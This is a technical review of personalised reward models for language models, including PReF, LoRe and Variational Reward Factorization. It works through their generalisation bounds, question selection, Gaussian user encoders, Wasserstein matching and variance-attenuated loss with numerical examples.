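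Volunteers compared GPT-4o's default answer, limited to a short paragraph, with a personalised one. To make the personalised answer, GPT-4o rewrote the default in many styles, each based on two random traits, and PReF picked the rewrite with the highest reward for that volunteer. The personalised answer won 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%). The interval is about twice as wide as 420 independent comparisons would give, which is consistent with how much the volunteers differed. Some nearly always preferred the personalised answer, while others were close to indifferent. The researchers suggest that their few traits may not have included anything the indifferent volunteers cared about. Their breakdown of individual results covers 25 of the 28 volunteers.

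This is good evidence that the whole procedure beats GPT-4o's default answers for people like these, but weaker evidence that personalisation helps, because the default answers were never rewritten. If most volunteers liked more enthusiastic answers, rewriting everyone's answers that way might have won just as often. A fairer test would have compared each volunteer's personalised answers with rewrites chosen using the average volunteer's weights, or another volunteer's. The basis functions came entirely from simulated users, so it is notable that they were useful for real ones at all.

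### New comparisons and new people

Barreto and colleagues call prediction for seen users intra-user generalisation and prediction for anyone in the population inter-user generalisation. The exact form of their bound for inter-user generalisation shows how much the number of people and the number of comparisons per person each matter. Suppose m people each make n comparisons, and scale the loss to lie between 0 and 1. For a given reward model, the average loss on these data differs from the average loss across the population by at most

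(1/3m)·[g + √(g² + 18·g·m·(V_within/n + V_between))],

with probability 1 − δ, where g = ln(2/δ). V_within is how much the loss varies between one person's comparisons, averaged over people. V_between is how much the average loss varies from person to person. More comparisons per person reduce only the part that comes from V_within.

To see the size of the effect, let V_within = 0.04, V_between = 0.01 and δ = 0.05.

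| People | Comparisons each | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.043 |
| 100 | unlimited | 0.042 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.011 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.006 |

With 100 people, unlimited comparisons per person are hardly better than 100 each. For a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when each person makes only one, which resembles the 1996 finding that surveys should ask more people fewer questions. In the experiments, accuracy for new users rose as the number of training users grew from 20 to 100.

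However, the bound limits only how misleading the training loss can be and does not guarantee that the loss will be low. If each person makes only one comparison, the data cannot show which preferences tend to occur in the same person, which a program needs to find useful basis functions. To apply the bound to new users, Barreto and colleagues also treat fitting the weights as part of the model, so each person must supply further comparisons for the fitting.

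A second version of the bound covers the reward model that training selects, and it grows with the variety of models available to training. Personalised models offer more variety than pooled ones, so if everyone has the same preferences, personalising may require more data without bringing any benefit. Both bounds concern an average over the population, so neither gives the uncertainty about a particular user.

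### Choosing the next question for one user

Shenfeld and colleagues do calculate uncertainty about a particular user, but only to decide what to ask her. After each answer, PReF refits her weights and computes the matrix

H = Σ p(1 − p)·ddᵀ + βI.

The sum runs over the questions asked so far, d is the difference between the two answers' basis scores, p is the predicted chance that the user picks the first answer, and I is the identity matrix. The next question is the pair of answers for which √(dᵀH⁻¹d) is largest.

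The rule comes from research on logistic bandits, problems in which a program learns from yes-or-no responses while choosing what to try next. Its derivation starts from a confidence set, a region around the estimated weights that contains the true weights with high probability. Moving the weights from their estimate to any point in this region changes the predicted reward gap between two answers by at most √(dᵀH⁻¹d) times a factor. This factor is the same for every pair of answers, so the program can ignore it when ranking questions.

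The formula also has a Bayesian interpretation. H is the curvature of the log posterior under PReF's Gaussian prior, so H⁻¹ is the covariance matrix that the Laplace approximation would give, and dᵀH⁻¹d is the variance of the reward gap for this user. For the user who picked the more formal answer three times, with β = 1, the uncertainty is 0.79 for a one-point difference in formality and 1 for a one-point difference in warmth, which has not been tested, so PReF asks about warmth. A two-point difference in formality would have an uncertainty of 1.57, and PReF would ask about formality again, which is why the theory limits the length of d.

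PReF can also construct a question by finding the direction in which H⁻¹ is largest and having a language model generate one response that scores high in that direction and one that scores low. Each question depends on the user's earlier answers, whereas Poddar and colleagues' encoder selected one batch of questions for all new users. In simulations, 15 questions chosen this way gave the same accuracy as more than 40 random ones.

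The measure ranks questions well, but it would be a poor error bar. The common factor in the proof grows exponentially with the number of basis functions. It cancels when questions are ranked, but it makes the guaranteed range for any particular reward far too wide to use. The Bayesian variance avoids that factor but depends on β and on the scale of the learned functions. Both the measure and the variance treat the basis functions as correct.

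### Planning all the questions in advance

Schacht and colleagues' method for image generators, which sets every choice probability to ½, can plan all the questions before the user answers any.

Suppose there is time for ten questions, each testing one point of either formality or warmth. Each question adds ¼ to the information about its trait, and a penalty with β = 1 adds 1 for each trait. Ten questions about formality would leave variances of 0.29 for formality and 1 for warmth, a total of 1.29. Five questions about each would leave a variance of 0.44 for each, a total of 0.89. Minimising this total is a standard criterion in optimal experimental design, the branch of statistics the method comes from.

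A theorem supports the use of information as the target. The inverse of the information matrix sets a lower limit on the error of an unbiased estimate. Schacht and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the expected squared error of the penalised estimate is at most C times the inverse of the information at the user's true weights. C equals (1 − r)⁻⁴, where r lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far the estimate may stray from the truth. C is about 1.5 at r = 0.1 but 16 at r = 0.5, so the guarantee is strong only once the estimate is already fairly good.

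The difficulty is the number of possible questions, because the method builds each image prompt from a sequence of words or phrases, and 100 phrases for each of five positions give ten billion prompts. The method therefore optimises how often each phrase should appear at each position, which takes only 500 numbers for each option shown to the user. With a fixed vocabulary, this problem provably has no misleading local optima. Planning ahead saves computation during the session, but PReF's step-by-step rule can adapt if the first answers reveal an unusual user.

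### Asking more or trusting less

Both methods use uncertainty to collect better data, but once they finish questioning the user, they score answers with the estimated weights alone. Because the reward is linear in the weights, averaging it over a whole distribution of weights gives the same ranking as using the mean. For example, if a user's weight on formality is equally likely to be −1 or 3, the expected reward for an extra point of formality is 1, the same as if the weight were known to be 1. Uncertainty does lower the predicted probability that she prefers an answer one point more formal, from 73% to 61%, but it changes which answer ranks first only if the developer also penalises uncertain rewards.

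Uncertainty about a user's weights matters more when the basis functions are still being learned. In training, each comparison updates a basis function in proportion to the user's estimated weight on it. Suppose a user's true weights are (0.3, 0.7) but her only choice so far was the formal answer, which she would pick 31% of the time. LoRe's rule would give her weights of (1, 0), and the program would attribute her choice entirely to formality. Asking her a few well-chosen questions would correct this, but that isn't possible with a dataset collected earlier.

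The developer could instead discount her comparisons until there is enough evidence about her weights. This requires no effort from her, but it adds no information and could reduce the influence of people with unusual tastes who supplied only a few choices. None of the factorised methods of 2025 does this. LoRe's loss does the opposite, since each choice counts for more when the user has made fewer.

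## Matching a user's distribution to shared preference types, April 2026

In April 2026, Lee and colleagues introduced Variational Reward Factorization (VRF), which combines the basis reward functions of LoRe and PReF with the user distributions of Variational Preference Learning. Its encoder turns a user's reference set into a Gaussian, and a fixed formula compares this Gaussian with K shared Gaussians called preference bases. Each preference basis represents one type of preference and has its own basis reward function. The closer the user's Gaussian is to a preference basis, the more weight that basis's reward function gets for that user.

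Lee and colleagues call this matching "uncertainty-aware" because it uses the spread of the user's Gaussian as well as its mean. Oddly, the spread shifts weight towards preference bases that are themselves broad, and it has no effect if all the bases are equally broad.

### One Gaussian per comparison

A language model from the Qwen3 family first reads the prompt and the answers. The encoder then takes one comparison at a time and outputs a mean and a variance for each of 64 latent variables. These describe where the user probably lies in a shared space of preferences, based on that choice alone. If the choice reveals little about the user, the variance should be large.

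In Variational Preference Learning, an attention layer sees all of a user's comparisons together before the encoder outputs a distribution. In VRF, no network sees two of them at once. Instead, the method multiplies the separate Gaussians, which gives another Gaussian with

1/σ_u² = Σ 1/σ_i² and μ_u = σ_u² · Σ μ_i/σ_i²,

where the sums run over the user's comparisons. The inverse of a variance is called the precision. The formula adds up the precisions and averages the means in proportion to precision, separately for each of the 64 numbers.

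Suppose one comparison gives a mean of 1 with standard deviation 0.5, and another gives a mean of −1 with standard deviation 1. Their precisions are 4 and 1, so the total precision is 5 and the combined variance is 0.2. The combined mean is (4 × 1 − 1 × 1)/5 = 0.6, which is closer to the mean of the more precise comparison.

The order of the comparisons doesn't matter, and adding one only requires updating two running totals. *MATE* (2026), a method for agents that must infer a hidden feature of their surroundings, uses the same property to justify summing its records of experience. The totals are enough to reconstruct the posterior if it is a product of Gaussian factors and the prior is uniform.

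### How the product treats evidence

Two comparisons with means of 1 and −1, each with a standard deviation of 1, combine to a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.5. If both means are 1, the combined mean is 1 and the variance is still 0.5. So contradiction between a user's comparisons does not itself raise the user variance. This is a deduction from the published equations, and it holds however well the encoder is trained, because the encoder cannot detect that one comparison contradicts another.

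This isn't necessarily a mistake. In the earlier formula for shrinking a user's ratings, the remaining variance depended on how many ratings she gave and how noisy they were, but not on whether they agreed. For the user with three formal choices, changing one to a casual choice would even lower the variance slightly, from 0.62 to 0.58. But if people fall into distinct types, contradictory choices should often leave more doubt about a user's type. With the three equally common types from the earlier example, one type is 70% likely after three formal choices, but no type is more than 44% likely after two formal choices and one casual one. VRF also assumes shared types, so its user variance should ideally respond to this kind of doubt.

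The product in VRF's formula has no separate term for the prior. *Exploiting Inferential Structure in Neural Processes* (2023) describes a similar way of combining evidence, but also multiplies in a Gaussian prior. If that prior were standard normal, one comparison with mean 1 and variance 1 would give the user's distribution a mean of 0.5, and ten such comparisons would give it a mean of 0.91. VRF's formula gives a mean of 1 in both cases.

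The encoder could learn to be cautious by giving each such comparison a mean of 0.5, but ten of them would then also average to 0.5. Real comparisons differ, and averaging more of them makes the mean more reliable. Even so, shrinkage normally starts an estimate near the population average and moves it away as similar evidence accumulates, and the product cannot do this. The amount of evidence is reflected only in the user variance.

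A single overconfident comparison can also outweigh all the others. Suppose nine comparisons each have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while a tenth has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The tenth has a precision of 25 and the other nine have a total precision of 9, so the combined mean is −0.47. *Generalized Product of Experts for Automatic and Principled Fusion of Gaussian Process* (2014) warns that a slightly wrong model can produce this combination of a biased mean and a variance that is too small.

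*Reliability-Aware Probabilistic Fusion for Multimodal Learning with Incomplete Evidence* (2026) combines evidence from different kinds of data, multiplying each source's precision by a learned reliability weight. A weight of 0.2 on the tenth comparison would reduce its precision to 5 and bring the combined mean to 0.29. In VRF, such a weight would help only if it depended on the user's other comparisons, because the encoder can already give any single comparison a lower precision. It could then discount contradictory evidence and near-copies of the same question, which the product treats as independent.

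### From distance to weights

Each preference basis is a Gaussian in the same 64-dimensional space as the users. VRF measures its distance from a user's Gaussian by the squared 2-Wasserstein distance. This is the smallest average squared distance that one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. For these Gaussians, whose dimensions are uncorrelated, it is

W_k² = Σ [(μ_u − μ_k)² + (σ_u − σ_k)²],

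where the sum runs over the 64 dimensions, and μ_k and σ_k are the mean and standard deviation of preference basis k. The distance is zero only if both the means and the spreads match. A softmax then turns the distances into weights:

w_u,k = exp(−W_k²/T) / Σ_j exp(−W_j²/T).

The temperature T sets how strongly the weights favour the nearest basis. If one basis is closer than another by 1 unit of squared distance, it gets 2.7 times as much weight at T = 1 and about 22,000 times as much at T = 0.1. Lee and colleagues tried 0.1 and 1.0 for the temperatures in their model.

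The last step is the usual weighted sum of the basis reward functions. A small network on top of the language model calculates all K basis scores for an answer. Training links each score to its preference basis because users near that basis put most weight on the score, so their choices shape it most.

The encoder, the preference bases and the basis reward functions are fixed before an unseen user arrives, so one forward pass is enough, with no fitting to her choices. The program runs her reference set through the language model and the encoder, multiplies the Gaussians, and calculates the distances and weights. Lee and colleagues measured 0.6 milliseconds per user for this step, compared with 0.2 for Variational Preference Learning and 83 to 114 for PAL, LoRe and PReF. For a million users, they put the time at under 10 minutes, compared with over 30 hours for PReF. These figures exclude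 the time the language model takes to process the comparisons, which every method needs, so the whole process would speed up by a smaller factor.

LoRe and PReF fit weights to a new user's choices, so they can correct weights that predict those choices badly. VRF is faster because it skips this fitting, but it never checks whether its inferred weights reproduce the choices in the reference set. The accuracy of an unseen user's weights therefore depends entirely on what the encoder learned from other people.

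### Keeping the types apart

Nothing described so far prevents two preference bases from coinciding. If they did, each user would give them equal weight, and their two basis reward functions would act as a single function, their average. If all K bases coincided, every user would have the same weights and VRF would become a pooled reward model. VRF therefore includes a separation loss that pushes the bases apart. Removing this loss lowered accuracy on all three of Lee and colleagues' datasets.

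VRF also needs to keep users near the bases, since distances to far-off bases are a poor guide to what a user wants. It does this with a mixture-of-Gaussians prior,

p(z) = (1/K) Σ N(z; μ_k, σ_k²),

where N(z; μ_k, σ_k²) is the density of preference basis k at the point z. The training loss includes 0.001 times the KL divergence from this prior, so it pulls users towards the bases. The divergence between a Gaussian and a mixture has no exact formula, so the program estimates part of it from five random draws. It needs these draws only for the penalty, because the distances and weights come directly from the means and standard deviations.

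A standard normal prior pulls every user towards the same point. Under the mixture prior, matching a user to any of the K bases incurs about the same penalty, which is ln K if the bases are well separated, or 2.08 for eight bases. The mixture prior therefore allows different types of user, but it does not rule out posterior collapse, because placing every user on the same basis would incur no greater penalty.

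Rossi and Allenby recommended mixtures of this kind for populations with several distinct groups. A full hierarchical model would also estimate how common each group is, whereas VRF's prior gives every type the same share. VRF does learn the bases from everyone's data, so their positions reflect the population.

In a test on PRISM with eight bases, each basis was dominant for some users, and the pattern was similar for seen and unseen users. It is reassuring that the encoder doesn't give all new users the same dominant basis, but this doesn't show that the weights it gives them are right.

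### What a user's uncertainty does to her weights

This example uses a single hidden number and two preference bases, a narrow one with mean −1 and standard deviation 0.2 and a wide one with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.8. The user's mean is 0, halfway between the two bases' means, so only the spreads can affect her weights. The table shows her weight on the wide basis.

| User's standard deviation | Squared distance to narrow basis | Squared distance to wide basis | Weight on wide basis, T = 1 | Weight on wide basis, T = 0.1 |
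|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 1.36 | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 1.36 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.97 |
| 2.0 | 4.24 | 2.44 | 0.86 | more than 0.99 |

As uncertainty about the user's preferences grows, her weights become equal and then increasingly favour the wide basis. If the narrow basis represents formality and the wide one represents warmth, the model increasingly treats her as someone who wants warmth, even though her mean favours neither.

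If the two bases had the same standard deviation, the term (σ_u − σ_k)² would be the same for both, and the softmax would cancel it. With equally wide bases at −1 and 1 and a user mean of 0.5, the nearer basis gets a weight of 0.88 whether the user's standard deviation is 0.1 or 10. If the encoder gave the user the same mean after one comparison as after thirty, the weights would also be the same, much as LoRe's estimate was the same after one formal choice as after thirty.

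These conclusions follow from the published equations, but Lee and colleagues' experiments do not test them directly. They imply that uncertainty moves weight towards wide bases, and that it makes the weights more equal only by coincidence. A method that drew many positions from the user's Gaussian, calculated the weights at each, and averaged them would behave differently. With equally wide bases, a user mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, averaging would lower the weight on the nearer basis from 0.88 to about 0.68, and that weight would approach one half as the standard deviation grew.

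VRF's rule might still lead it to learn a form of shrinkage, in which a user whose preferences are uncertain gets roughly the average person's reward. If the users with the least data put much of their weight on wide bases during training, their choices would shape those bases' reward functions, which might then come to score answers as a typical person would. One could test this by checking whether the widest bases have the most generic reward functions, and whether a user's predicted rewards move towards the pooled model's when she has fewer comparisons.

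The number of comparisons can change between training and use, which complicates such a test. In PRISM, the average reference set had 3.0 comparisons in training and 9.6 for unseen users in the final test. If the comparisons were equally informative, this alone would cut the user variance to about a third. In the example, the standard deviation for a user with mean 0 would then fall from 0.8 to 0.45, and her weight on the wide basis would fall from 0.59 to 0.48, without any change in her apparent tastes.

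The equations also raise doubt about whether the user variance is the right size. Unlike Variational Preference Learning, VRF passes no random draw to the reward model, so training cannot make predictions less noisy by narrowing a user's distribution. Multiplying the variance of every comparison by 4 would double the user's standard deviation but leave her mean unchanged, because the mean depends only on the comparisons' relative precisions. If the bases were all equally wide, her weights and predicted choices would not change either.

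The encoder can learn from predictions which comparisons to weight more heavily, but it may learn little from them about the overall level of uncertainty. If the bases differ in width, the predictions depend on that level, but only through the shift between narrow and wide bases. Any other information about the level has to come from the prior penalty, which pulls a user's spread towards the width of nearby bases. That width describes how broad a type of preference is, and there is no reason it should match how much remains unknown about one user of that type.

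### Wasserstein distance and KL divergence

Recommender systems used this kind of matching before VRF. *Probabilistic Metric Learning with Adaptive Margin for Top-K Recommendation* (2021) represents users and items as Gaussians and predicts that a user will like the items closest to her in Wasserstein distance. The paper uses this distance because it is a true metric, meaning that it is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality, and because it is quick to calculate for Gaussians. *Wasserstein Dependent Graph Attention Network for Collaborative Filtering with Uncertainty* (Li, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same softmax over negative Wasserstein distances to set how much each item influences a user's representation.

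The obvious alternative is the KL divergence, which for one-dimensional Gaussians q and p is

KL(q ‖ p) = ½[(μ_q − μ_p)²/σ_p² + σ_q²/σ_p² − 1 − ln(σ_q²/σ_p²)].

Li and colleagues object that this divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, can be large for distributions that are close together, and violates the triangle inequality. They add that training can break down if the distributions do not overlap. Gaussians always overlap to some extent, so in VRF the divergence would be finite, though it could be very large.

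The metric properties matter less for VRF than for a recommender system. VRF always compares a user with a basis, so it could fix the order of comparison. It also uses the squared distance, as does the formula Li and colleagues print, and squared distances violate the triangle inequality too. For points at 0, 1 and 2, the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, but the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to 2.

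The size of the numbers is a better argument. The next table repeats the example with the user halfway between the narrow and wide bases, at T = 1.

| Weight on wide basis | User's standard deviation 0.2 | User's standard deviation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared Wasserstein distance | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| KL(user ‖ basis) | more than 0.99 | more than 0.99 |
| KL(basis ‖ user) | 0.002 | 0.71 |

KL(user ‖ basis) divides by the variance of the basis, so it is 25 times more sensitive to the gap between the means when the basis has a standard deviation of 0.2 than when it has a standard deviation of 1. This makes the narrow basis look extremely far away, and the wide basis gets nearly all the weight for both the confident and the uncertain user. KL(basis ‖ user) gives nearly all the weight to the narrow basis for the confident user and most of it to the wide basis for the uncertain user. The Wasserstein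 distance is equally sensitive to the gap at both standard deviations. Its weights are much steadier, and so is training.

Yet KL(basis ‖ user) may be useful for handling uncertainty because it divides the gap between the means by the user's variance, so the gap counts for less when the user is uncertain. With equally wide bases at −1 and 1 and a user mean of 0.5, the nearer basis would get a weight of 0.98 if the user's standard deviation were 0.5, 0.73 if it were 1, and 0.56 if it were 2. The Wasserstein weight is 0.88 in all three cases. This KL divergence is not a complete solution, though, because with bases of different widths it would still favour the wide one for a very uncertain user.

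KL divergence also doesn't depend on the units of the hidden space. Doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves it unchanged but multiplies the squared Wasserstein distance by 4, which makes the weights more extreme. Since VRF sums the distances over 64 dimensions, a small difference in each could give one basis nearly all the weight. Training can adjust the positions to avoid this, but the weights then depend on an arbitrary scale.

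A deeper difficulty is that the Wasserstein distance subtracts a basis's spread from a user's as if they measured the same thing. Li and colleagues note that in their system a user's variance reflects varied interests and uncertain behaviour, while an item's variance reflects the range of categories it covers. They therefore avoid passing variances directly from items to users, though their distance still compares the two. VRF's matching treats a large user variance and a large basis variance as a good fit, even though the first may mean that the user has made only two comparisons and the second means that a type of preference is broad.

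### Four users

Lee and colleagues illustrate VRF with four users from PRISM and a model with eight preference bases, although twelve bases gave the best accuracy on that dataset. To name each basis, they showed the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 ten choices from the five users nearest to that basis and asked what drove those choices. They then had it assign each choice the four users made to one of the eight names.

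The table gives each user's standard deviation, averaged over the 64 hidden numbers. The last column, calculated from the product formula, gives the standard deviation each comparison would have if all of a user's comparisons were equally precise. This is σ_u times the square root of the number of comparisons that user made.

| User | Comparisons | Types of choice | σ_u | Implied standard deviation of one comparison |
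|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 19 | All "factual and clear" | 0.24 | 1.0 |
| B | 3 | "Direct and structured" | 0.75 | 1.3 |
| C | 10 | Five different types | 0.56 | 1.8 |
| D | 10 | Five "direct and structured", five "empathetic and principled" | 0.36 | 1.1 |

Users A and B are both consistent, and Lee and colleagues attribute B's larger spread to there being less data on B. The formula supports this. If their comparisons were equally precise, B's standard deviation would be 2.5 times A's, and the actual ratio is 3.1.

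They attribute the difference between C and D to the diversity of C's preferences. But the product formula does not account for disagreement between comparisons, so C's larger spread can only come from less precise individual comparisons. C's choices may have been harder to interpret one by one. The encoder may also have learned that certain choices tend to come from people with varied tastes, in which case diversity would be indirectly connected to the spread. D's choices split evenly between two types, yet the implied standard deviation of a single comparison is almost the same for D as for A, whose choices are all of one type. This is expected if disagreement has no effect of its own.

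The names also overlap. An answer can easily be both "factual and clear" and "direct and structured", so the number of types a user's choices cover depends partly on how Claude divides them up. Four users chosen as illustrations can show that the variances look sensible in some cases, but not how often they do.

Lee and colleagues conclude from these users that VRF separates what a person prefers from how confident the estimate is. VRF stores the two separately, as a mean and a variance, and the example of A and B suggests the variance responds to the amount of data. User D shows a limit of describing a person with a single Gaussian. D's mean lies between the two types, so D gets a mixture of both reward functions on every prompt. If D wants directness when asking for instructions and empathy when describing a personal problem, the mixture is wrong both times, and more comparisons would only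 reduce the variance around it. Lee and colleagues leave adapting the weights to each prompt for future work.

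## Using variance to weaken doubtful training signals, April 2026

VRF's matching step gives each user one set of weights, and the ordinary log loss would treat those weights as certain. To reduce the influence of uncertain estimates, Lee and colleagues replaced it with a variance-attenuated loss, which divides the predicted reward gap by a factor that grows with the gap's variance. However, this variance measures how much the basis reward functions disagree about a pair of answers. It can be large even when a user's weights are well estimated, and zero when they are poorly estimated.

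### The mean and variance of the verdicts

Take a comparison in which a user chose y⁺ over y⁻. Each basis reward function gives a verdict on the pair,

Δφ_k = φ_k(x,y⁺) − φ_k(x,y⁻),

which is positive if that function favours the answer she chose. The loss uses the mean and variance of these verdicts, weighted by the user weights:

μ_Δ = Σ w_u,k Δφ_k and σ_Δ² = Σ w_u,k (Δφ_k − μ_Δ)².

The mean verdict is the usual personalised reward gap. The reward-gap variance σ_Δ² is the average squared distance of the verdicts from that mean. If two functions give verdicts of 2 and −1 and the user's weights are (0.5, 0.5), the mean is 0.5. Each verdict is 1.5 away from the mean, so the variance is 1.5² = 2.25.

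Lee and colleagues then treat the gap as a Gaussian random variable with this mean and variance. This approximation is rough when there are only two verdicts, because the gap can then only be 2 or −1. The predicted probability of the user's choice becomes the average of the sigmoid over the Gaussian. This average has no exact formula. Sun and colleagues estimated it from random draws, while Lee and colleagues use an approximation from 1992.

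### MacKay's approximation

The approximation comes from *The evidence framework applied to classification networks* (MacKay, 1992). MacKay argued that a classifier's output should be averaged over the posterior for its parameters. Using only the most probable parameters makes the predictions too confident, and he called the correction "moderation".

*Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) sets out the derivation. The sigmoid has nearly the same shape as Φ, the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. At zero, the sigmoid's slope is 1/4 and Φ's is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. Stretching Φ sideways until the slopes match gives

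σ(z) ≈ Φ(√(π/8)·z).

The average of this stretched Φ over a Gaussian does have an exact formula, Φ(μ_Δ/√(8/π + σ_Δ²)). Applying the same approximation in reverse turns Φ back into a sigmoid:

P(y⁺ ≻ y⁻ | x, u) ≈ σ(μ_Δ/√(1 + πσ_Δ²/8)).

The last step isn't necessary, because computers can calculate Φ directly, but it usually improves the result. With a mean of 3 and a variance of 1, the true average is 93.1%, while the final formula gives 92.7% and stopping at Φ gives 94.4%. In the example with verdicts of 2 and −1, the true average over the Gaussian is 58.8% and the formula gives 59.0%, so MacKay's approximation introduces very little error here.

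The variance in MacKay's method comes from the posterior, so it falls as data accumulate. The user who picked the more formal answer all three times had a most probable weight of 0.88 with a variance of 0.62. Moderation lowers her predicted chance of doing so next time from 70.7% to 68.8%. For the user with 30 choices, it lowers the prediction only from 76.1% to 75.5%. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) describes a similar use in fine-tuning, with a variance calculated from the posterior over the model's parameters. Lee and colleagues use a different variance in the same formula.

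### The loss in numbers

The variance-attenuated loss is the negative logarithm of the moderated probability:

L = −log σ(μ_Δ/√(1 + πσ_Δ²/8)).

In the ordinary loss, the gradient with respect to the reward gap has a magnitude of 1 minus the predicted probability of the user's choice. In this loss, the gradient with respect to the mean has a magnitude of that quantity divided by √(1 + πσ_Δ²/8). The table compares the two losses for verdicts of 2 and −1.

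| User weights | Mean | Variance | Probability, ordinary | Probability, attenuated | Push, ordinary | Push, attenuated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 2.25 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 1.7 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| (1, 0) | 2.0 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The first and last rows fit Lee and colleagues' description. When all the weight is on one basis, the variance is zero and the loss equals the ordinary loss. When the weights are evenly spread, the push falls by about a fifth.

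In the middle row, however, the push becomes slightly stronger. Variance makes the prediction less sensitive to the mean, which weakens the push, but it also lowers the predicted probability of the correct choice, which leaves more error to correct. Differentiating the formula shows that the second effect is larger when the moderated probability is above about 78%, so adding variance to a confident, correct prediction gives that comparison more influence on the mean.

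The variance also has to be large to matter. Because the weights sum to 1, it cannot exceed a quarter of the squared difference between the highest and lowest verdicts, so verdicts of 2 and −1 give a variance of at most 2.25. Halving the gap inside the sigmoid would require the highest and lowest verdicts to differ by at least 5.5 points.

### Disagreement between bases and ignorance about a user

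If both bases give a verdict of 0.5, any weights that sum to 1 give a gap of 0.5, so the variance is zero. This is reasonable for that pair, because knowing more about the user would not change the prediction. But the loss depends on a user's weights only where the bases disagree, so it may not be attenuated at all for a user about whom the model knows nothing.

Even there, it does not distinguish uncertainty about a user's tastes from tastes known to be mixed. Suppose 500 comparisons have established that one user's weights are (0.5, 0.5). A second user is new, and her weights are equally likely to be (0.9, 0.1) or (0.1, 0.9), so her average weights are also (0.5, 0.5). With verdicts of 2 and −1, the first user's reward gap is known to be 0.5. The second user's gap is either 1.7 or −0.7, with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 1.44.

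A variance that measured only uncertainty about the weights would therefore be 0 for the well-known user and 1.44 for the new user. Lee and colleagues' formula gives 2.25 for both. For the new user, 1.44 of this comes from uncertainty about her weights and 0.81 from the disagreement that would remain if her weights were known. For the well-known user, all 2.25 comes from disagreement between the bases, and further data would not reduce it.

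Whether the prediction for the well-known user should be attenuated depends on what her weights mean. She may balance formality and warmth in every choice, in which case her gap is 0.5 and the ordinary prediction of 62% is right. Or she may choose purely by formality half the time and purely by warmth the other half. The correct prediction is then the average of σ(2) and σ(−1), which is 57%, and the attenuated 59% is closer to it than 62%. The variance formula fits the second kind of user, because it treats each verdict as occurring with probability equal to its weight, while the weighted sum that defines the reward fits the first.

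If the weights are meant as probabilities of this sort, the approximations are unnecessary, because a program could calculate σ(Δφ_k) for each basis and average the results exactly with only K sigmoids.

The variance discount fails when the estimate of a user's weights is overconfident. After a single formal choice, LoRe's fitting rule gave a new user weights of (1, 0), though her true weights might have been (0.3, 0.7). Weights of (1, 0) would give a reward-gap variance of zero for every pair of answers, so the loss would use her choices at full strength when a discount would help most. VRF infers its weights differently, but it would have the same problem with any user whom the encoder wrongly placed close to one basis.

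VRF calculates a user variance, which measures uncertainty about the user, but the loss uses it only through the weights. In the earlier example with one narrow and one wide preference basis, increasing the user variance eventually concentrated the weights on the wide basis. The next table shows how this affects the reward-gap variance if the two bases give verdicts of 2 and −1.

| User's standard deviation | Reward-gap variance, T = 1 | Reward-gap variance, T = 0.1 |
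|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.18 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 0.8 | 2.18 | 0.23 |
| 2.0 | 1.10 | practically 0 |

The user with a standard deviation of 2 is the least certain of the four and gets the least attenuation. These results are deduced from the published equations, and trained bases may be similar enough in width to avoid the worst cases. But then the user's spread would hardly affect her weights, and therefore the loss.

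Lee and colleagues support their account with a proof that the reward-gap variance is a concave function of the weights, and they say that it increases as the weights become more diffuse. This is true with two bases, where the variance is largest at (0.5, 0.5), but concavity doesn't imply it with three or more. If the verdicts are 2, −1 and 0.5, weights of (0.5, 0.5, 0) give a variance of 2.25, while equal weights on all three give only 1.5. The variance is largest when the weight is split between the two most extreme verdicts, and moving some weight to a moderate third basis reduces the variance.

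### Effects on rankings and training

For fixed weights and basis functions, the new loss never changes which of two answers ranks higher, because it divides the gap between their scores by a positive number. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* cites a proof of the same property for two-class problems in general. In any case, Lee and colleagues rank answers by the plain weighted sum w_u·φ, both to measure accuracy and to choose the best of several answers. Any difference in accuracy between the two losses must therefore come from what the model learns in training.

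When the model predicts a choice wrongly, training can reduce the loss by making the bases' verdicts differ more, without correcting the average verdict. Suppose the user picked the other answer in the example, which makes the verdicts −2 and 1 and the mean −0.5. The ordinary loss is 0.97, but accounting for the variance of 2.25 lowers it to 0.89. The reduction is larger for more confident mistakes. With a mean of −3, the loss is 3.05 if the variance is zero and 1.63 if it is 9.

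With weights of (0.5, 0.5), the ordinary loss pushes both verdicts equally hard towards the chosen answer. When the prediction is right, the attenuated loss pushes harder on the verdict that disagrees with the choice (a gradient of 0.17 against 0.13), which brings the two verdicts closer together. When the prediction is wrong, it pushes harder on the verdict that already agrees with the choice (0.25 against 0.18), which moves them further apart.

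A preference basis that correctly predicts a choice the others get wrong receives more of the credit, which could help the bases specialise in different kinds of preference. VRF also has a separation loss, but it acts on the bases' positions in the hidden space and not directly on their verdicts. Any gain in accuracy that came from such specialisation would have little to do with uncertainty about users.

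The attenuated loss also limits how confident a prediction can become. Suppose a user with weights of (0.5, 0.5) always makes choices like the one in the example. Under the ordinary loss, training can raise the predicted probability towards 100% by scaling up all the basis scores. Under the attenuated loss, this also scales up the spread of the verdicts, so the probability never exceeds 63%. It can rise further only if training shifts her weights towards the basis that matches her choices or brings the bases' verdicts closer together. With weights of (0.9, 0.1), the limit is 95%. The loss therefore favours concentrated weights for a consistent user, regardless of how many comparisons she has supplied.

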